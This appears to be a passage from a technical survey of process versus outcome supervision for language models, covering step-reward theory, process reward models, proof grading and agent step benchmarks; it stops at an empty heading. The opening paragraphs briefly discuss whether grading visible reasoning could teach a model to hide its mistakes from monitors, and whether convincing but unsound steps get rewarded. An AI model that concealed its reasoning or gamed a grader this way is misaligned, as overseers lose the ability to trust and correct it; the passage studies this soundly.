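The rubric experiment gives the reply more support. Unexplained jumps, which conceal where an answer came from, became much rarer, and the model wrote more harmless errors where a reader could see them. One would not expect the latter from a model learning to hide its mistakes. Ye and colleagues' result also supports the reply, since Claude, which had no part in the training, found slightly fewer flaws. But neither experiment tested whether the model reached its answer through the written derivation.

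The reply is right that penalising a mathematical error is different from penalising a confession, but in both cases the grader's only input is text. The risk is lower when the final-answer check decides the reward and step scores only select among right answers, because convincing steps then can't get a wrong answer rewarded. The selection still favours whatever steps are convincing to the PRM.

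If a model has a separate reasoning block, developers could also grade the mathematics in the visible reply without penalizing the reasoning before it, which would leave that reasoning available for monitoring. None of these experiments tested this, and habits learned in the reply might carry over to the reasoning, since the same network writes both.

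## Can labels at one level replace labels at the other?

A program can check thousands of final answers with almost no labor or compute, while step labels take expert time or many rollouts, so developers would like to know whether enough outcome labels make step labels unnecessary. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) explains that a learner with outcome labels sees each step but not whether it was correct. Comparing many responses may let the learner infer some of this missing information.

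### Recovering step rewards from totals

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, a learner can work out enough about step rewards from their totals to train a model well. They consider a fixed collection of responses with H steps each. Every step earns a reward, but the labels record only the total for each response. The learner uses least squares to find the reward function whose totals best fit the recorded ones, then fills in a reward for every step with that function. Any training method that needs step rewards can then use the completed data.

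The argument has three premises:

- The total reward of a response is the sum of its step rewards.
- The data cover the relevant steps, so any step that a policy under consideration takes often also appears reasonably often in the data.
- The set of reward functions that the learner chooses from contains the true one.

If these hold, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy π satisfies

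|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≲ H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n)

Here J(π) is the average total reward that π earns, and Ĵ(π) is the same average calculated with the recovered step rewards. There are n labelled responses and |R| candidate reward functions, and ≲ leaves out a constant factor. The coverage measure C is the largest ratio of how often π takes a step to how often that step appears in the data.

The error shrinks with the square root of the number of responses and grows only polynomially with the number of steps. If responses become twice as long, eight times as many labelled responses are enough to keep the same accuracy, provided that coverage doesn't get worse.

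An invented example shows how the learner can evaluate a response that nobody has labelled. Two openings lead to the same intermediate line, and two endings continue from it. The table gives the recorded totals.

| | Ending 1 | Ending 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Opening 2 | 3 | not in the data |

Switching to opening 2 lowers the total by 2 points and switching to ending 2 lowers it by 1, so the missing total must be 2. But the totals are the same whether opening 1 is worth 3 and ending 1 is worth 2, or they are worth 4 and 1, so the learner can't determine how much each part is worth.

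Jia and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their theorem bounds the error in the totals, but errors on individual steps can be large and cancel out. Those errors matter to someone who wants to know which step is wrong, though not to a developer who only wants to know which policy gets more reward.

The coverage premise is also demanding for language models. Suppose the old policy chose between two options with equal probability at each of 20 steps, and the new policy always takes the first option. The new policy takes each of its steps twice as often as the old one did, so C is 2, but it writes its complete response 2²⁰ (about a million) times as often. The theorem is valuable because it depends on the ratio for steps, not the ratio for complete responses.

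However, C is based on comparing steps taken from the same state, and when a model writes text, the state is normally the whole prefix. Jia and colleagues point out, in discussing a related training method, that the last state then contains the entire response. Step coverage is then the same as whole-response coverage, so the advantage disappears. The advantage returns only if different prefixes can count as the same state, for example if two derivations reach 5x = 6x − 14 by different routes and can continue in the same ways. The theorem also assumes fixed data, whereas a model in reinforcement learning keeps writing new responses. Jia and colleagues leave that case for future work.

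### Advantage and value as step rewards

A developer who can sample rollouts can also turn outcome labels into step rewards by estimating the value before and after each step. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage of any policy can serve as a process reward. The policy that earns the most total advantage also earns the most original reward, because the advantages of a response add up to its final result minus V₀, and V₀ is the same for every response to the same question.

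Choosing the policy with the highest total value does not guarantee the best possible reward. Jia and colleagues construct a case in which that policy's reward falls at least 1/3 short of the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A weak model starts half its responses with a rough estimate, which gives the right answer to 60% of problems however it continues. It starts the other half with a full derivation, which it completes correctly 10% of the time. Its overall chance of success, V₀, is therefore 0.35. The table shows the average values when the model follows each approach to the end without a mistake.

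| Approach | Values after steps 1, 2 and 3 | Sum of values | Sum of advantages | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough estimate | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 1.8 | +0.25 | 60% |
| Full derivation | 0.1, 0.2, 1.0 | 1.3 | +0.65 | 100% |

A model would learn to estimate if trained on the sum of values and to derive if trained on the sum of advantages. Monte Carlo labels estimate value, so a developer who adds up the scores of a PRM trained on them risks teaching the model to estimate. Jia and colleagues call the widespread use of values in place of rewards "theoretically incorrect".

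The result for advantages is limited because it holds for any policy, including useless ones. If a policy never solves the problem, the value stays at 0 until the last step, and all the advantage falls on the final answer, so the process reward is just the final-answer check. Using the advantage leaves the best policy unchanged, but it doesn't guarantee faster learning. A step can also have a large positive advantage and still be wrong, as in the last line of Response B.

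### When every step has to succeed

The first premise, that rewards are additive, is the least natural for reasoning. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, examine what happens with and without it.

For sums, they calculate the cost of having only totals. With good coverage, a learner needs on the order of H⁴/ε² labelled responses to come within ε of the best total reward. They prove that no method can do substantially better. With step labels, the corresponding minimum from earlier work is H³/ε². (Their total reward can be as high as H, while Jia and colleagues' is at most 1, so the powers of H in the two papers are not directly comparable.)

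The extra factor of H applies to the number of responses, not labels. For 20 steps, the learner needs about 20 times as many responses, but each has one label instead of 20, so the total number of labels is about the same. Outcome labels are also much cheaper. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis, derives a similarly moderate gap for training verifiers. By its formula, outcome supervision needs about 6.7 times as many examples for 20 steps and 21.7 times as many for 100.

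Whole-answer labels are a much worse substitute for step labels when a response counts only if every step succeeds. Ren and Xie describe a task with one right and one wrong option at each step. The data come from random choices, and each response is labeled 1 if every choice was right and 0 otherwise. With 20 steps, a random response has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of success. Until the data contain a success, every label is 0, and each response rules out just one sequence of choices.

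Ren and Xie prove that even with 2^(H−2) responses, or 262,144 for 20 steps, any method will on average fall at least 1/8 short of the best success rate on some version of the task. Getting closer takes on the order of 2^H responses. Coverage of individual steps is good (C = 2), so the difficulty comes from how the label combines the steps.

Other labels would make the same 20-step task easy:

| Label on each random response | Responses needed |
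|---|---|
| whether each step is right | 1 |
| how many steps are right | about 20 |
| whether all the steps are right | about a million |

Suppose a problem has 20 steps with two options each. One response with step labels is enough to find every right option, because a step marked wrong means the other option is right. If we are told only the number of right steps, we usually need about 20 responses, since each gives one equation in 20 unknowns.

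*The Critical Horizon* also defines a compromise in which the learner gets a label only after every k steps. Suppose a label after every fifth step records whether everything so far is right, and the learner can write new responses as it goes. The learner can then solve the task five steps at a time. Each block of five steps takes 32 attempts on average, so the whole task takes about 128.

A mathematical derivation is closer to the all-steps case than to the sum, because one sign error can invalidate everything after it. Under the strict standard for complete responses, it matches the all-steps case exactly. Checking only the final answer is slightly more lenient, since a model can correct an error or reach the right answer by luck. A sum better describes an exam with marks for each part, or a program scored by how many tests it passes.

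Even so, models such as DeepSeek-R1 learned a great deal from final-answer checks, partly because they did not start from random choices. The table shows the chance that a whole response is right if every step has the same independent chance of being right.

| Chance for each step | 20 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in a million | practically zero |
| 90% | 12% | 1 in 1.4 billion |
| 99% | 82% | 13% |

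A strong starting policy therefore makes outcome labels informative by producing enough successes to learn from. Ren and Xie's analysis depends on the starting policy in a similar way. One of their two measures of difficulty can grow as fast as p^(−2H), where H is the number of steps and p is the smallest chance of choosing correctly at a step. For 20 steps, p^(−2H) is about a trillion if p is 0.5 and about 1.5 if p is 0.99.

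The growth is still exponential, so the problem can return when responses are long enough. Similarly, a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of responses that all fail. But Ren and Xie's task is unusually hard, because knowing the right choice at one step doesn't help a model find the right choice at another. By contrast, a model that learns to expand brackets correctly in an easy problem can use that skill in a hard one.

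A task that stops at the first failure falls between these two cases. In Ren and Xie's example, a run that earns 1, 1 and −1 and then stops has the same total, 1, as a run that earns 0.1 at each of ten steps. Step labels would distinguish the run that failed from the one that made slow, steady progress.

An outcome label can also record which of two complete responses is better. Both papers extend their results for sums to these comparisons. Ren and Xie find the same dependence on the number of responses and the coverage, apart from factors that depend on how reliably the comparisons reflect the rewards.

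These figures are all numbers of responses and don't include the computation needed to learn from them. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) studies a harsher restriction by comparing a learner that sees the model's intermediate text with one that sees only its final output. There is no general limit on how many more examples the second learner may need to be as accurate as the first. The paper adds that an efficient algorithm may not exist for some of the sample sizes it derives.

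### Step scores from outcome labels

These theorems are about training a policy. Training a grader to find errors is different because it requires correct scores for individual steps. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) introduced the implicit PRM, the best-known attempt to get such scores from outcome labels.

An implicit PRM uses two copies of a language model. The developer leaves one copy unchanged as a reference and trains the other. The score of a response is

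r(y) = β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference give to the response, and β is a fixed scale. Training raises this score for responses with right answers and lowers it for the others.

A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the successive parts, so the logarithm turns the response score into a sum of step scores:

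sₜ = β · log(π(yₜ | q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / π_ref(yₜ | q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

A step scores highly if training on outcomes made the model more likely to write it. *AgentRM* (2025) derives the same score as the change in value from one step to the next, which is a kind of advantage.

*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* reports that its grader did better on the MATH problems than the graders it was compared with. Additional training on the Math-Shepherd step labels did not improve it further. But these were Monte Carlo labels, which are poor evidence of correctness, so good step labels might still have helped.

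Implicit PRMs are much worse at locating errors. Suppose the response score for Response C is −1.5, which corresponds to an 18% chance of being right. The step scores could be +1.0, +0.5 and −3.0, which correctly place the error in the last line. They could also be −0.8, −0.7 and 0, which wrongly place it in the two sound lines. Both sets add up to −1.5, so they fit the training label equally well. Other responses that share some of these lines will narrow the possibilities, but may not leave only one.

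*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) tested an implicit PRM on ProcessBench, where the grader has to find the first error. The PRM got an F1 of 23.8 when it judged each step by the total score of the prefix, and 25.4 when it used only the step's own score. Fan and colleagues trained several graders from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, which makes for a fairer comparison. TIPS, in the last row, is their own method.

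| Grader | Labels used in training | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit PRM | 3,200 outcome labels | 26.7 |
| Implicit PRM | 197,000 outcome labels | 41.5 |
| PRM that outputs a score | Monte Carlo step labels | 61.7 |
| The original model, prompted to judge each step | none | 63.8 |
| TIPS | 3,200 outcome labels | 77.7 |

The implicit PRMs were worse than the untrained model they came from. The model could already judge steps fairly well when it wrote out its analysis, and the implicit PRMs made no use of that ability.

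### Rewarding only the final verdict

TIPS (Thinking-Induced Process Supervision) also trains on outcome labels, but has the grader check the steps in writing. The grader reads a problem and a numbered solution, writes an analysis, labels each step as right or wrong, and gives a verdict on the final answer. The reward is 1 if the verdict matches the outcome label and 0 otherwise. The step labels don't affect the reward. GRPO then reinforces everything the grader wrote in its successful attempts, including the analysis and the step labels.

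The idea is that checking the steps carefully tends to produce a correct verdict. In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, the problem is to evaluate 0 raised to a very large power. The solution gives 1, citing the rule that any positive integer raised to the power 0 is 1. Even before training, the grader detected that the solution had confused the base with the exponent and rejected the answer. Training makes this kind of checking more likely.

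The improvement was largest for a version of the Qwen model that already reasons at length before answering. Training on 3,200 labelled responses raised its F1 from 60.3 to 85.2. The other version's F1 rose by 13.9 points when it wrote an analysis as well as the labels, but by only 0.7 points when Fan and colleagues had it output the labels alone.

Better problem-solving doesn't explain the gain. The version that rose to 77.7 did no better than before on the 2026 AIME and somewhat worse on another mathematics competition. The researchers also used the usual method, rewarding right answers, to train a copy of it to solve problems. That copy did slightly better on the AIME, but its F1 on ProcessBench was only 62.8.

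Some of the gain probably came from an ability the models already had. Before training, the reasoning version solved 80% of the AIME problems but had an F1 of only 52.1 when checking solutions to school problems. Training raised that F1 to 89.5. A model that can solve competition problems presumably has enough knowledge to check school arithmetic, so training may have taught it to apply that knowledge consistently and to label steps in the required way. If so, outcome labels could replace step labels here because earlier training had already taught the model what a correct step looks like.

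The verdicts of an older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on final answers improved quickly, but its F1 on ProcessBench peaked early and then declined. Fan and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to recognise wrong solutions without properly checking their steps. They recommend stopping training when the accuracy of the verdicts levels off and the analyses start getting shorter.

Two annotators with doctoral-level training also checked 60 judgements by the version that scored 77.7. The version located the first error correctly in 47 cases, but explained the error correctly in only 38 of those. Locating an error correctly can therefore be partly luck, as can reaching the right final answer.

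The gains were smaller when the solutions were records of agents using tools. Across three models, average accuracy in locating the first error rose by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points, reaching at most 49.1%. Fan and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to a looser connection between steps and outcomes. An agent can fail because it omitted an action, even when none of its recorded steps is clearly wrong.

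### How much the analysis has to reveal

Fan and colleagues express this connection as a bound on how much information the analysis must contain about the steps:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(Pₑ) − H(D | Y, R)

In this formula, H stands for uncertainty in bits, not the number of steps. Z is the written analysis, Y is the set of correct step labels, and D is whether the final answer is right. R is what the grader has already worked out internally before it starts writing. The terms on the right are:

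- the uncertainty about the final answer before the analysis
- the uncertainty that corresponds to the grader's error rate, Pₑ
- the uncertainty about the final answer that would remain even if the grader knew all the correct step labels

Suppose that, before grading, the answer is equally likely to be right or wrong, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. The grader's final verdict is wrong 10% of the time, which corresponds to 0.47 bits. If the step labels leave 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the answer, the analysis must contain at least 1 − 0.47 − 0.1 = 0.43 bits of information about the steps. If they leave 0.5 bits, the minimum falls to 0.03 bits.

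False positives are one source of the remaining uncertainty. Suppose that half of all responses have right answers and that the labels tell us about the answer only by showing whether the response contains an error. The remaining uncertainty is then about 0.1 bits if 3% of the right-answer responses contain an error, and about 0.5 bits if 29% do. These percentages are close to the ProcessBench rates for school problems (3.5%) and OlympiadBench (32.2%).

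The bound guarantees almost nothing at the second rate. Yet training raised the best TIPS grader's F1 on OlympiadBench from 59.5 to 83.5. Its success on hard problems must therefore depend on something the bound leaves out, perhaps the skills it had before training and what it learned from easier training problems.

The bound also doesn't guarantee that the grader can locate an error. In a ten-step solution, the first error could be at any of the ten steps, or there could be no error, and specifying which of these 11 cases holds can take up to 3.5 bits. Specifying only whether there is an error takes at most 1 bit. An analysis with 0.43 bits of information about the steps might therefore reveal only that there is an error, not where it is. The evidence that TIPS teaches a grader to find errors comes instead from ProcessBench and the human check.

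Getting better at locating errors also did little to help the grader choose answers. Given eight responses to each problem, the grader with an F1 of 85.2 picked a correct one 73.3% of the time, compared with 72.8% before training.

### From step labels to a verdict on the whole

Inferring step quality from outcomes requires many responses. But the step labels of a single response can be enough to determine whether the whole response is correct, because under the strict standard, a complete response is correct exactly when all its steps are.

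*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* describes a common way to use this connection to train a PRM. The PRM gives each step a probability of being correct, assuming that the earlier steps are correct. These probabilities determine how likely each step is to be the first error. Suppose a PRM gives the three steps of Response B probabilities of 0.95, 0.30 and 0.50.

| First error | Calculation | Probability |
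|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.05 | 5% |
| Step 2 | 0.95 × 0.70 | 66.5% |
| Step 3 | 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.50 | 14.25% |
| None | 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.50 | 14.25% |

The last row is the PRM's evaluation of the complete response. Training the PRM on the location of the first error therefore also produces a response-level grader without additional labels.

Once a step is wrong, however, step labels alone don't determine whether the final answer is right. Under Uesato and colleagues' rule, which counts everything after an error as wrong, Responses B and D have the same labels (correct, incorrect, incorrect), but only B ends with the right answer.

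Labels that stop at the first error also don't show whether a response recovered from it. Response E and a response that never corrects its mistake may both have one step labeled correct, the next labeled incorrect, and the rest unlabeled. To tell them apart, a grader needs labels for the later steps and has to know which earlier steps each later step relies on.

A missing step has no label of its own, so a verdict on the whole answer based on step labels depends on whether the labelling rules count the gap as an error in the next step.

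Finally, a verdict on the complete response may be about something other than correctness. If a reader prefers the shorter of two derivations that are sound throughout, correctness labels for the steps can't explain the preference, because every step in both is labeled correct.

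## Proofs and tool-using agents

Suppose the fraction problem had said "Prove that the numerator is 14." Responses A and B would then both end with the result given in the question, and so could a response with no mathematics. The final-answer check would pass all three, so a grader has to judge a proof by its reasoning alone. Tool-using agents, by contrast, usually produce a result that can be checked, but their steps are actions, which can do harm that the result doesn't show.

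### A proof needs more than correct steps

Final answers are more useful for grading some competition problems than others. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) includes one problem that asks only for a proof about the digits of certain large numbers, so there is no final answer to compare with a key. Another asks for all pairs of numbers with a certain property, and most of the work lies in showing that no other pairs qualify. As with false positives in ordinary problems, a right answer there doesn't establish that the reasoning is sound.

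Under the strict standard used so far, a response passes if every step is right, but a proof must also be complete. *LeanSide* (2026) collected 137 proofs from user studies of a system that helps people check their reasoning. Experts found 56 fully correct and 57 with at least one wrong step. The other 24 contained only correct steps but were incomplete.

Suppose someone trying to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n writes that if n is even, then n² is even too, and so is the sum. That is true, but it leaves out odd numbers. If the proof stops there, a step-level grader finds nothing wrong. If the writer adds "so n² + n is always even," the grader can reject that line because it doesn't follow. A grader who compares the whole proof with the statement will notice the gap either way.

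### Formal proofs, where the levels coincide

A formal proof is written in a language, such as Lean, that a program can check. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) write that this checking is easy because every line has exactly one meaning and every part of the proof states what it assumes and what it concludes. The verdict on the whole proof follows from the verdicts on its parts, because the checker accepts the proof only if it accepts every step and the steps establish the stated theorem. If a case is missing, part of the theorem is unproved and the checker rejects the proof.

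Formal rules also settle disputes over missing steps. Graders disagree over whether "x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, so x = 14" skips too much. A formal checker applies rules that everyone knows in advance, accepting the jump if they allow it and rejecting it otherwise.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) measured the downside of this strictness in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*. They asked 24 models to write proofs in a logical language simple enough to explain in a short prompt. A strict checker rejected any proof that broke the rules of the language, while a more tolerant one allowed superficial slips and reported the first substantive error.

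| Model | Strict checker | Tolerant checker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 99% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 21% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 15% |

Accuracy was 19 percentage points higher on average with the tolerant checker. The difference was small for GPT-4o, which rarely found a proof, and for Claude Opus 4.5, which made few slips. It was largest for models in between, whose proofs often followed the right plan but were written incorrectly. A strict verdict on the whole proof doesn't distinguish a misplaced bracket from a false inference, but reporting the first substantive error does. Grok-4 made one such error when it misapplied modus tollens to "if B then A" and "not B," from which nothing follows about A.

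Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found that models often reject an invalid inference when they see it alone, even though they used it in their own proofs. A model can therefore judge a single step better than its own proofs suggest. This was one of the easier tasks in their benchmark, and 90% of its problems had proofs of at most 36 lines. Some of the harder tasks were too difficult for every model they tested.

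In one problem that Arkoudas and Batzoglou describe, the premises are a fact, A1, and seven rules that lead from it to the goal, A8. GPT-5.2 and three other models found the same eight-step direct proof and cited the statements each step follows from. Vampire, a theorem prover, had produced a proof by contradiction with 16 intermediate results. A formal checker can accept both proofs because it tests whether each step follows and doesn't compare the proof with a reference solution.

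### What a formal checker leaves open

A checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches what mathematicians meant. Suppose someone formalised the claim about n² + n but wrote "for every even number n" instead of "for every whole number n." The checker would correctly accept the argument that leaves out odd numbers, because that argument proves the statement as written. To rule this out, someone who understands the problem has to read the formal statement and its definitions, which is usually much less work than reading the proof.

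Barkallah and colleagues add a similar check for proofs in ordinary language, as the closest substitute for an answer key. Before looking for errors, a model compares the statement the proof establishes with the problem it was supposed to solve.

A rejection can also be misleading. *ProofGap* (2026) lists three possible reasons why an ordinary proof fails after translation into a formal language: the argument may be wrong, the translation may have changed the goal, or the model writing the formal proof may have failed to prove a provable goal. It cites a study in which several models wrote many ordinary-language proofs that graders judged fully correct, but almost no successful formal proofs for the same problems. Experts had reviewed the formal statements, so mistranslated goals were not the main cause. The models often cited library results that don't exist or left their formal proofs unfinished.

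Because of this ambiguity, *FaithSieve* (2026) uses formal checks as evidence for finding the first error in an ordinary proof. It scores the verdict on the whole proof separately from the location of the error. *LeanSide*, which also relies on formal checking, rarely passed a faulty proof but rejected 15 of the 56 correct ones.

### Graders of proofs in ordinary language

Most proofs are in ordinary language, and a grader has to decide how serious each fault is. Ma and colleagues studied this with 435 proofs that three models from 2025 wrote for 145 competition problems, drawn from six competitions. Experts scored each proof from 0 to 7, as many competitions do, using a marking scheme for each problem. Two experts independently graded 41% of the proofs, and their scores were within one point of each other on 87.5% of those proofs.

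A marking scheme awards points for parts of the argument, but not for individual lines. For one problem about polynomials, it gives 1 point for simplifying the problem and 2 points for each of three later stages, but limits the total to 5 if the proof of a key lemma is flawed. Adding up points gives credit for good work even if the proof fails, while the limit reflects a judgement of how much an error damages the whole proof.

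The researchers' automatic grader, ProofGrader, is OpenAI's o3 given a reference solution and the marking scheme. It grades each proof five times and takes the median. Its scores differed from the experts' by 0.93 points on average. It scored 10.8% of the proofs more than one point too high and 12.2% more than one point too low.

Some of the excess marks went to proofs with fatal gaps, which ProofGrader tended to treat as missing justification and give partial credit. In one such proof, DeepSeek R1 based the rest of its argument on the false claim that a certain expression is never negative. ProofGrader also gave marks to proofs that followed the structure of the marking scheme even when their central claim was false.

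ProofGrader was sometimes too harsh on proofs that recover from a mistake. In one case, R1 began with incorrect equations, started again and found a valid argument. The human experts graded only the final argument, as a lenient grader would for Response E, but ProofGrader also penalised the abandoned attempt. It sometimes counted one flaw twice, or treated a mislabelled point in a geometry proof as if the error invalidated everything after it.

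The grader needs the reference solution and the grading scheme. Without either, the score from a single grading by o3 was off by 1.68 points on average, usually because it was too high. In one case, o3 gave a proof 7 points for being "essentially correct," but when it had the reference material, it found a serious logical flaw and gave the same proof 1 point.

Asking the grader to find errors before assigning a score did not reliably help. The average scoring error fell from 1.37 to 1.25 points for the weaker o4-mini but rose from 0.96 to 1.07 for o3. Ma and colleagues compared three graders, and each was least accurate on proofs written by a model from its own family.

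Partial credit helps in choosing the best of several proofs. When o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, human experts gave the ones ProofGrader chose an average of 4.14 points. Those chosen by a grader that only marked proofs correct or incorrect averaged 2.48, and the best available proofs averaged 4.62. A pass-or-fail grader can't rank proofs with the same mark, and on hard problems nearly all of them may fail. Some of ProofGrader's advantage comes from the reference material, though, because a grader that used the same scale without it did much worse.

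### Grading a proof piece by piece

Graders could also check each step separately, as a formal checker does. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Sun (2026), an independent researcher, compared ways of doing this on 21 AI-written proofs of research problems. In the most elaborate, an agent expands each step into a detailed derivation, records every assumption and outside theorem it uses, and accepts the proof only if it can justify every step. The table shows averages over three trials. A rejection counts only if the grader also identified a faulty step.

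| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof at once | 8.3 | 7.7 | 16.0 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof at once | 7.3 | 8.0 | 15.3 |
| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 9.0 | 9.0 | 18.0 |
| Codex 5.4, expanding every step | 8.0 | 10.0 | 18.0 |

Expanding every step caught all the invalid proofs but also rejected three valid ones, so it did no better overall than reading one sentence at a time. Two of those three proofs divided by numbers that the stated conditions allow to be zero. Specialists assume these numbers are positive, but neither proof included this assumption. A strict grader is right that the written steps don't cover zero, though a specialist would call the objection pedantic.

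The test is also small, and its problems have been discussed publicly, so it can't settle the matter. When Sun asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to find flaws or significant gaps in each whole proof, it judged all 21 correctly. Sun suspects, perhaps rightly, that Gemini had learned from published discussions of these problems, but the result still leaves little support for the claim that only step-by-step checking can find such errors.

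Barkallah and colleagues divide a proof differently, using a model to rewrite it as blocks, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. A grader then checks each block on the assumption that the blocks it relies on are correct, and a final stage decides which objections matter. In one olympiad solution, an early result shows that a set can't contain both a number and its negative. A later argument wrongly infers from this that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. The set {1, −2} is a counterexample. The mistake is easier to see when the earlier result appears next to the argument that misuses it.

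The method was tested on 16 research proofs in which mathematicians had found 24 errors. Checking each proof block by block once found 66% of the errors, compared with 54% for reading the whole proof once, a difference of about three errors. About three-quarters of each method's objections were justified. On 200 proofs of competition problems, both methods found around 90% of the errors after eight passes, but the block method raised 28% fewer false objections per proof.

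Grading the original steps one at a time worked less well than the full method, whether or not the grader could see the rest of the proof. The benefit therefore seems to come from stating what each part relies on, not just from dividing the proof into smaller parts.

### When a step is an action

For an agent, a step may be a web search, a change to a database or an email. Suppose two agents each try to move a team meeting to Friday for a user. The first cancels a customer's appointment by mistake and then moves the meeting. The second checks everyone's calendar and finds a suitable time, but can't book it because the booking service is down. If an evaluator checks only whether the meeting is now on Friday, the first agent passes and the second fails.

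*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of how often good and bad steps occur in the same run (an agent's complete attempt at a task). Five models attempted 200 tasks from four existing benchmarks, producing 1,000 runs, and people labelled all 8,509 steps.

| Tasks | Wrong steps in successful runs | Right steps in failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions answered from Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 25.5% |
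| GAIA (research with web tools) | 12.4% | 27.1% |
| BFCL (use of software tools) | 3.8% | 64.3% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service conversations) | 8.0% | 47.3% |

In the failed BFCL runs, nearly two-thirds of the steps were correct, so a training method that penalised every step of those runs equally would mostly penalise correct steps.

The labels are +1 for a correct step that makes progress, −1 for an incorrect or harmful one, and 0 for a neutral one. An agent often has to explore because it can't know in advance which pages exist or what a tool will return. If it opens a sensible web address and gets an error page, the step is neutral. If it keeps repeating the failed request unchanged, the repetitions get −1. Automatic graders were worst at recognising neutral steps and often labelled them +1, perhaps because it may become clear only later whether a search was useful.

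The benchmark also has an error-propagation rule, under which every step that depends on a mistake gets −1 until the agent corrects the mistake or starts an unrelated part of the task. For example, if an agent looks up the wrong customer, a correctly formed request to change that customer's booking is also wrong. Two independent annotators agreed on 89.1% of the labels.

The best of the 20 graders tested, a version of Gemini 3 Flash that reasons before answering, labelled 81.6% of the steps correctly. Its first-error accuracy, the share of runs in which it identified the first wrong step or correctly found none, was only 65.8%. Once a run has gone wrong, a grader can often correctly label the later steps as bad without identifying the first wrong one. TIPS, the grader trained only on final verdicts, also improved less at locating errors in agent runs than in mathematics.

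The share of correct steps can make a weak agent look better than it is. Suppose two agents each take three good steps and then make the same mistake. One gives up immediately, so 75% of its steps are correct. The other takes six more steps that build on the mistake, which lowers its share to 30%. Fan and colleagues found this pattern in the smallest of their five models, which had the lowest success rate but a relatively high share of correct steps because it tended to stop early on difficult tasks. They recommend first-error accuracy as a fairer measure, but it compares graders rather than agents. To compare agents, a researcher could report how often each one makes an error and how far into the task the first error happens.

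### Combining verdicts on runs and steps

Across the 20 models, graders that were better at predicting whether a run succeeded also tended to be better at labelling its steps, with a correlation of 0.81. This doesn't show that one skill produces the other, because the models ranged from small open ones to large commercial ones, and the larger ones are better at most things. Some models with similar accuracy on whole runs also differed considerably in how well they labelled steps.

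The two kinds of judgement can still complement each other. Fan and colleagues had five models choose among eight runs for each GAIA task, using the predicted outcome, the share of good steps, or both. The combined method first keeps the runs that the grader predicts were successful, then uses their step labels to choose among them.

| Grader | Predicted outcome | Share of good steps | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
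| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 37.7% | 47.2% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 35.9% | 49.1% | 50.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2% | 45.3% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 56.6% | 54.7% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.6% | 54.7% | 58.5% |

Combining step labels with the predicted outcome worked better than using the predicted outcome alone for every grader, though the first grader did best with step labels alone. The percentages are consistent with a set of 53 tasks, so the gains over the predicted outcome range from one task to eight. The combined method beat a majority vote, which scored 49.1%, with only three of the five graders. At least one of the eight runs succeeded on 77.4% of the tasks, so even the best grader missed many successful runs.

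The error-propagation rule helped only the better graders. When each grader instead judged every step independently of earlier mistakes, the combined method's score fell from 64.2% to 50.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and from 58.5% to 52.8% for Gemini. For the ordinary DeepSeek-V3.2, it rose from 49.1% to 52.8%. The rule can make a weak grader's mistakes worse, because a grader that wrongly marks an early step as an error will also reject good steps that depend on it.

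### Choosing the next action

*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests graders on one decision at a time. Each of its 984 cases gives the history of a task and two possible next actions, one right and one plausible but wrong, and the grader has to pick the right one. Some wrong actions come from giving a model part of a known solution and asking it for the next step. Others come from failed runs, where a language model later located the first error and proposed a correction.

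In one case, a user asks an agent to copy some files into a backup folder. The copying tool works only on files in the current folder, so the right action is to change folders first. The wrong action copies the files directly, using their full paths, which seems reasonable without knowledge of that restriction. The grader therefore has to know the tool's rules as well as what the user wants.

Guessing would score 50%. Four PRMs trained for mathematics or web browsing scored between 49% and 53%, so their training barely helped here. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 75.1%, and a small model that Li and colleagues trained on tool use scored 78.6%. The small model's lead comes entirely from the BFCL cases, where it scored 86.4% and Claude scored 45.9%; Claude did at least as well on each of the other three parts of the benchmark. The small model had been trained on other BFCL cases.

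The researchers also used these graders to choose among eight candidates on two of the underlying benchmarks. Graders that had scored below 50% often made the agent perform worse than it did without them.

### Actions that cannot be undone

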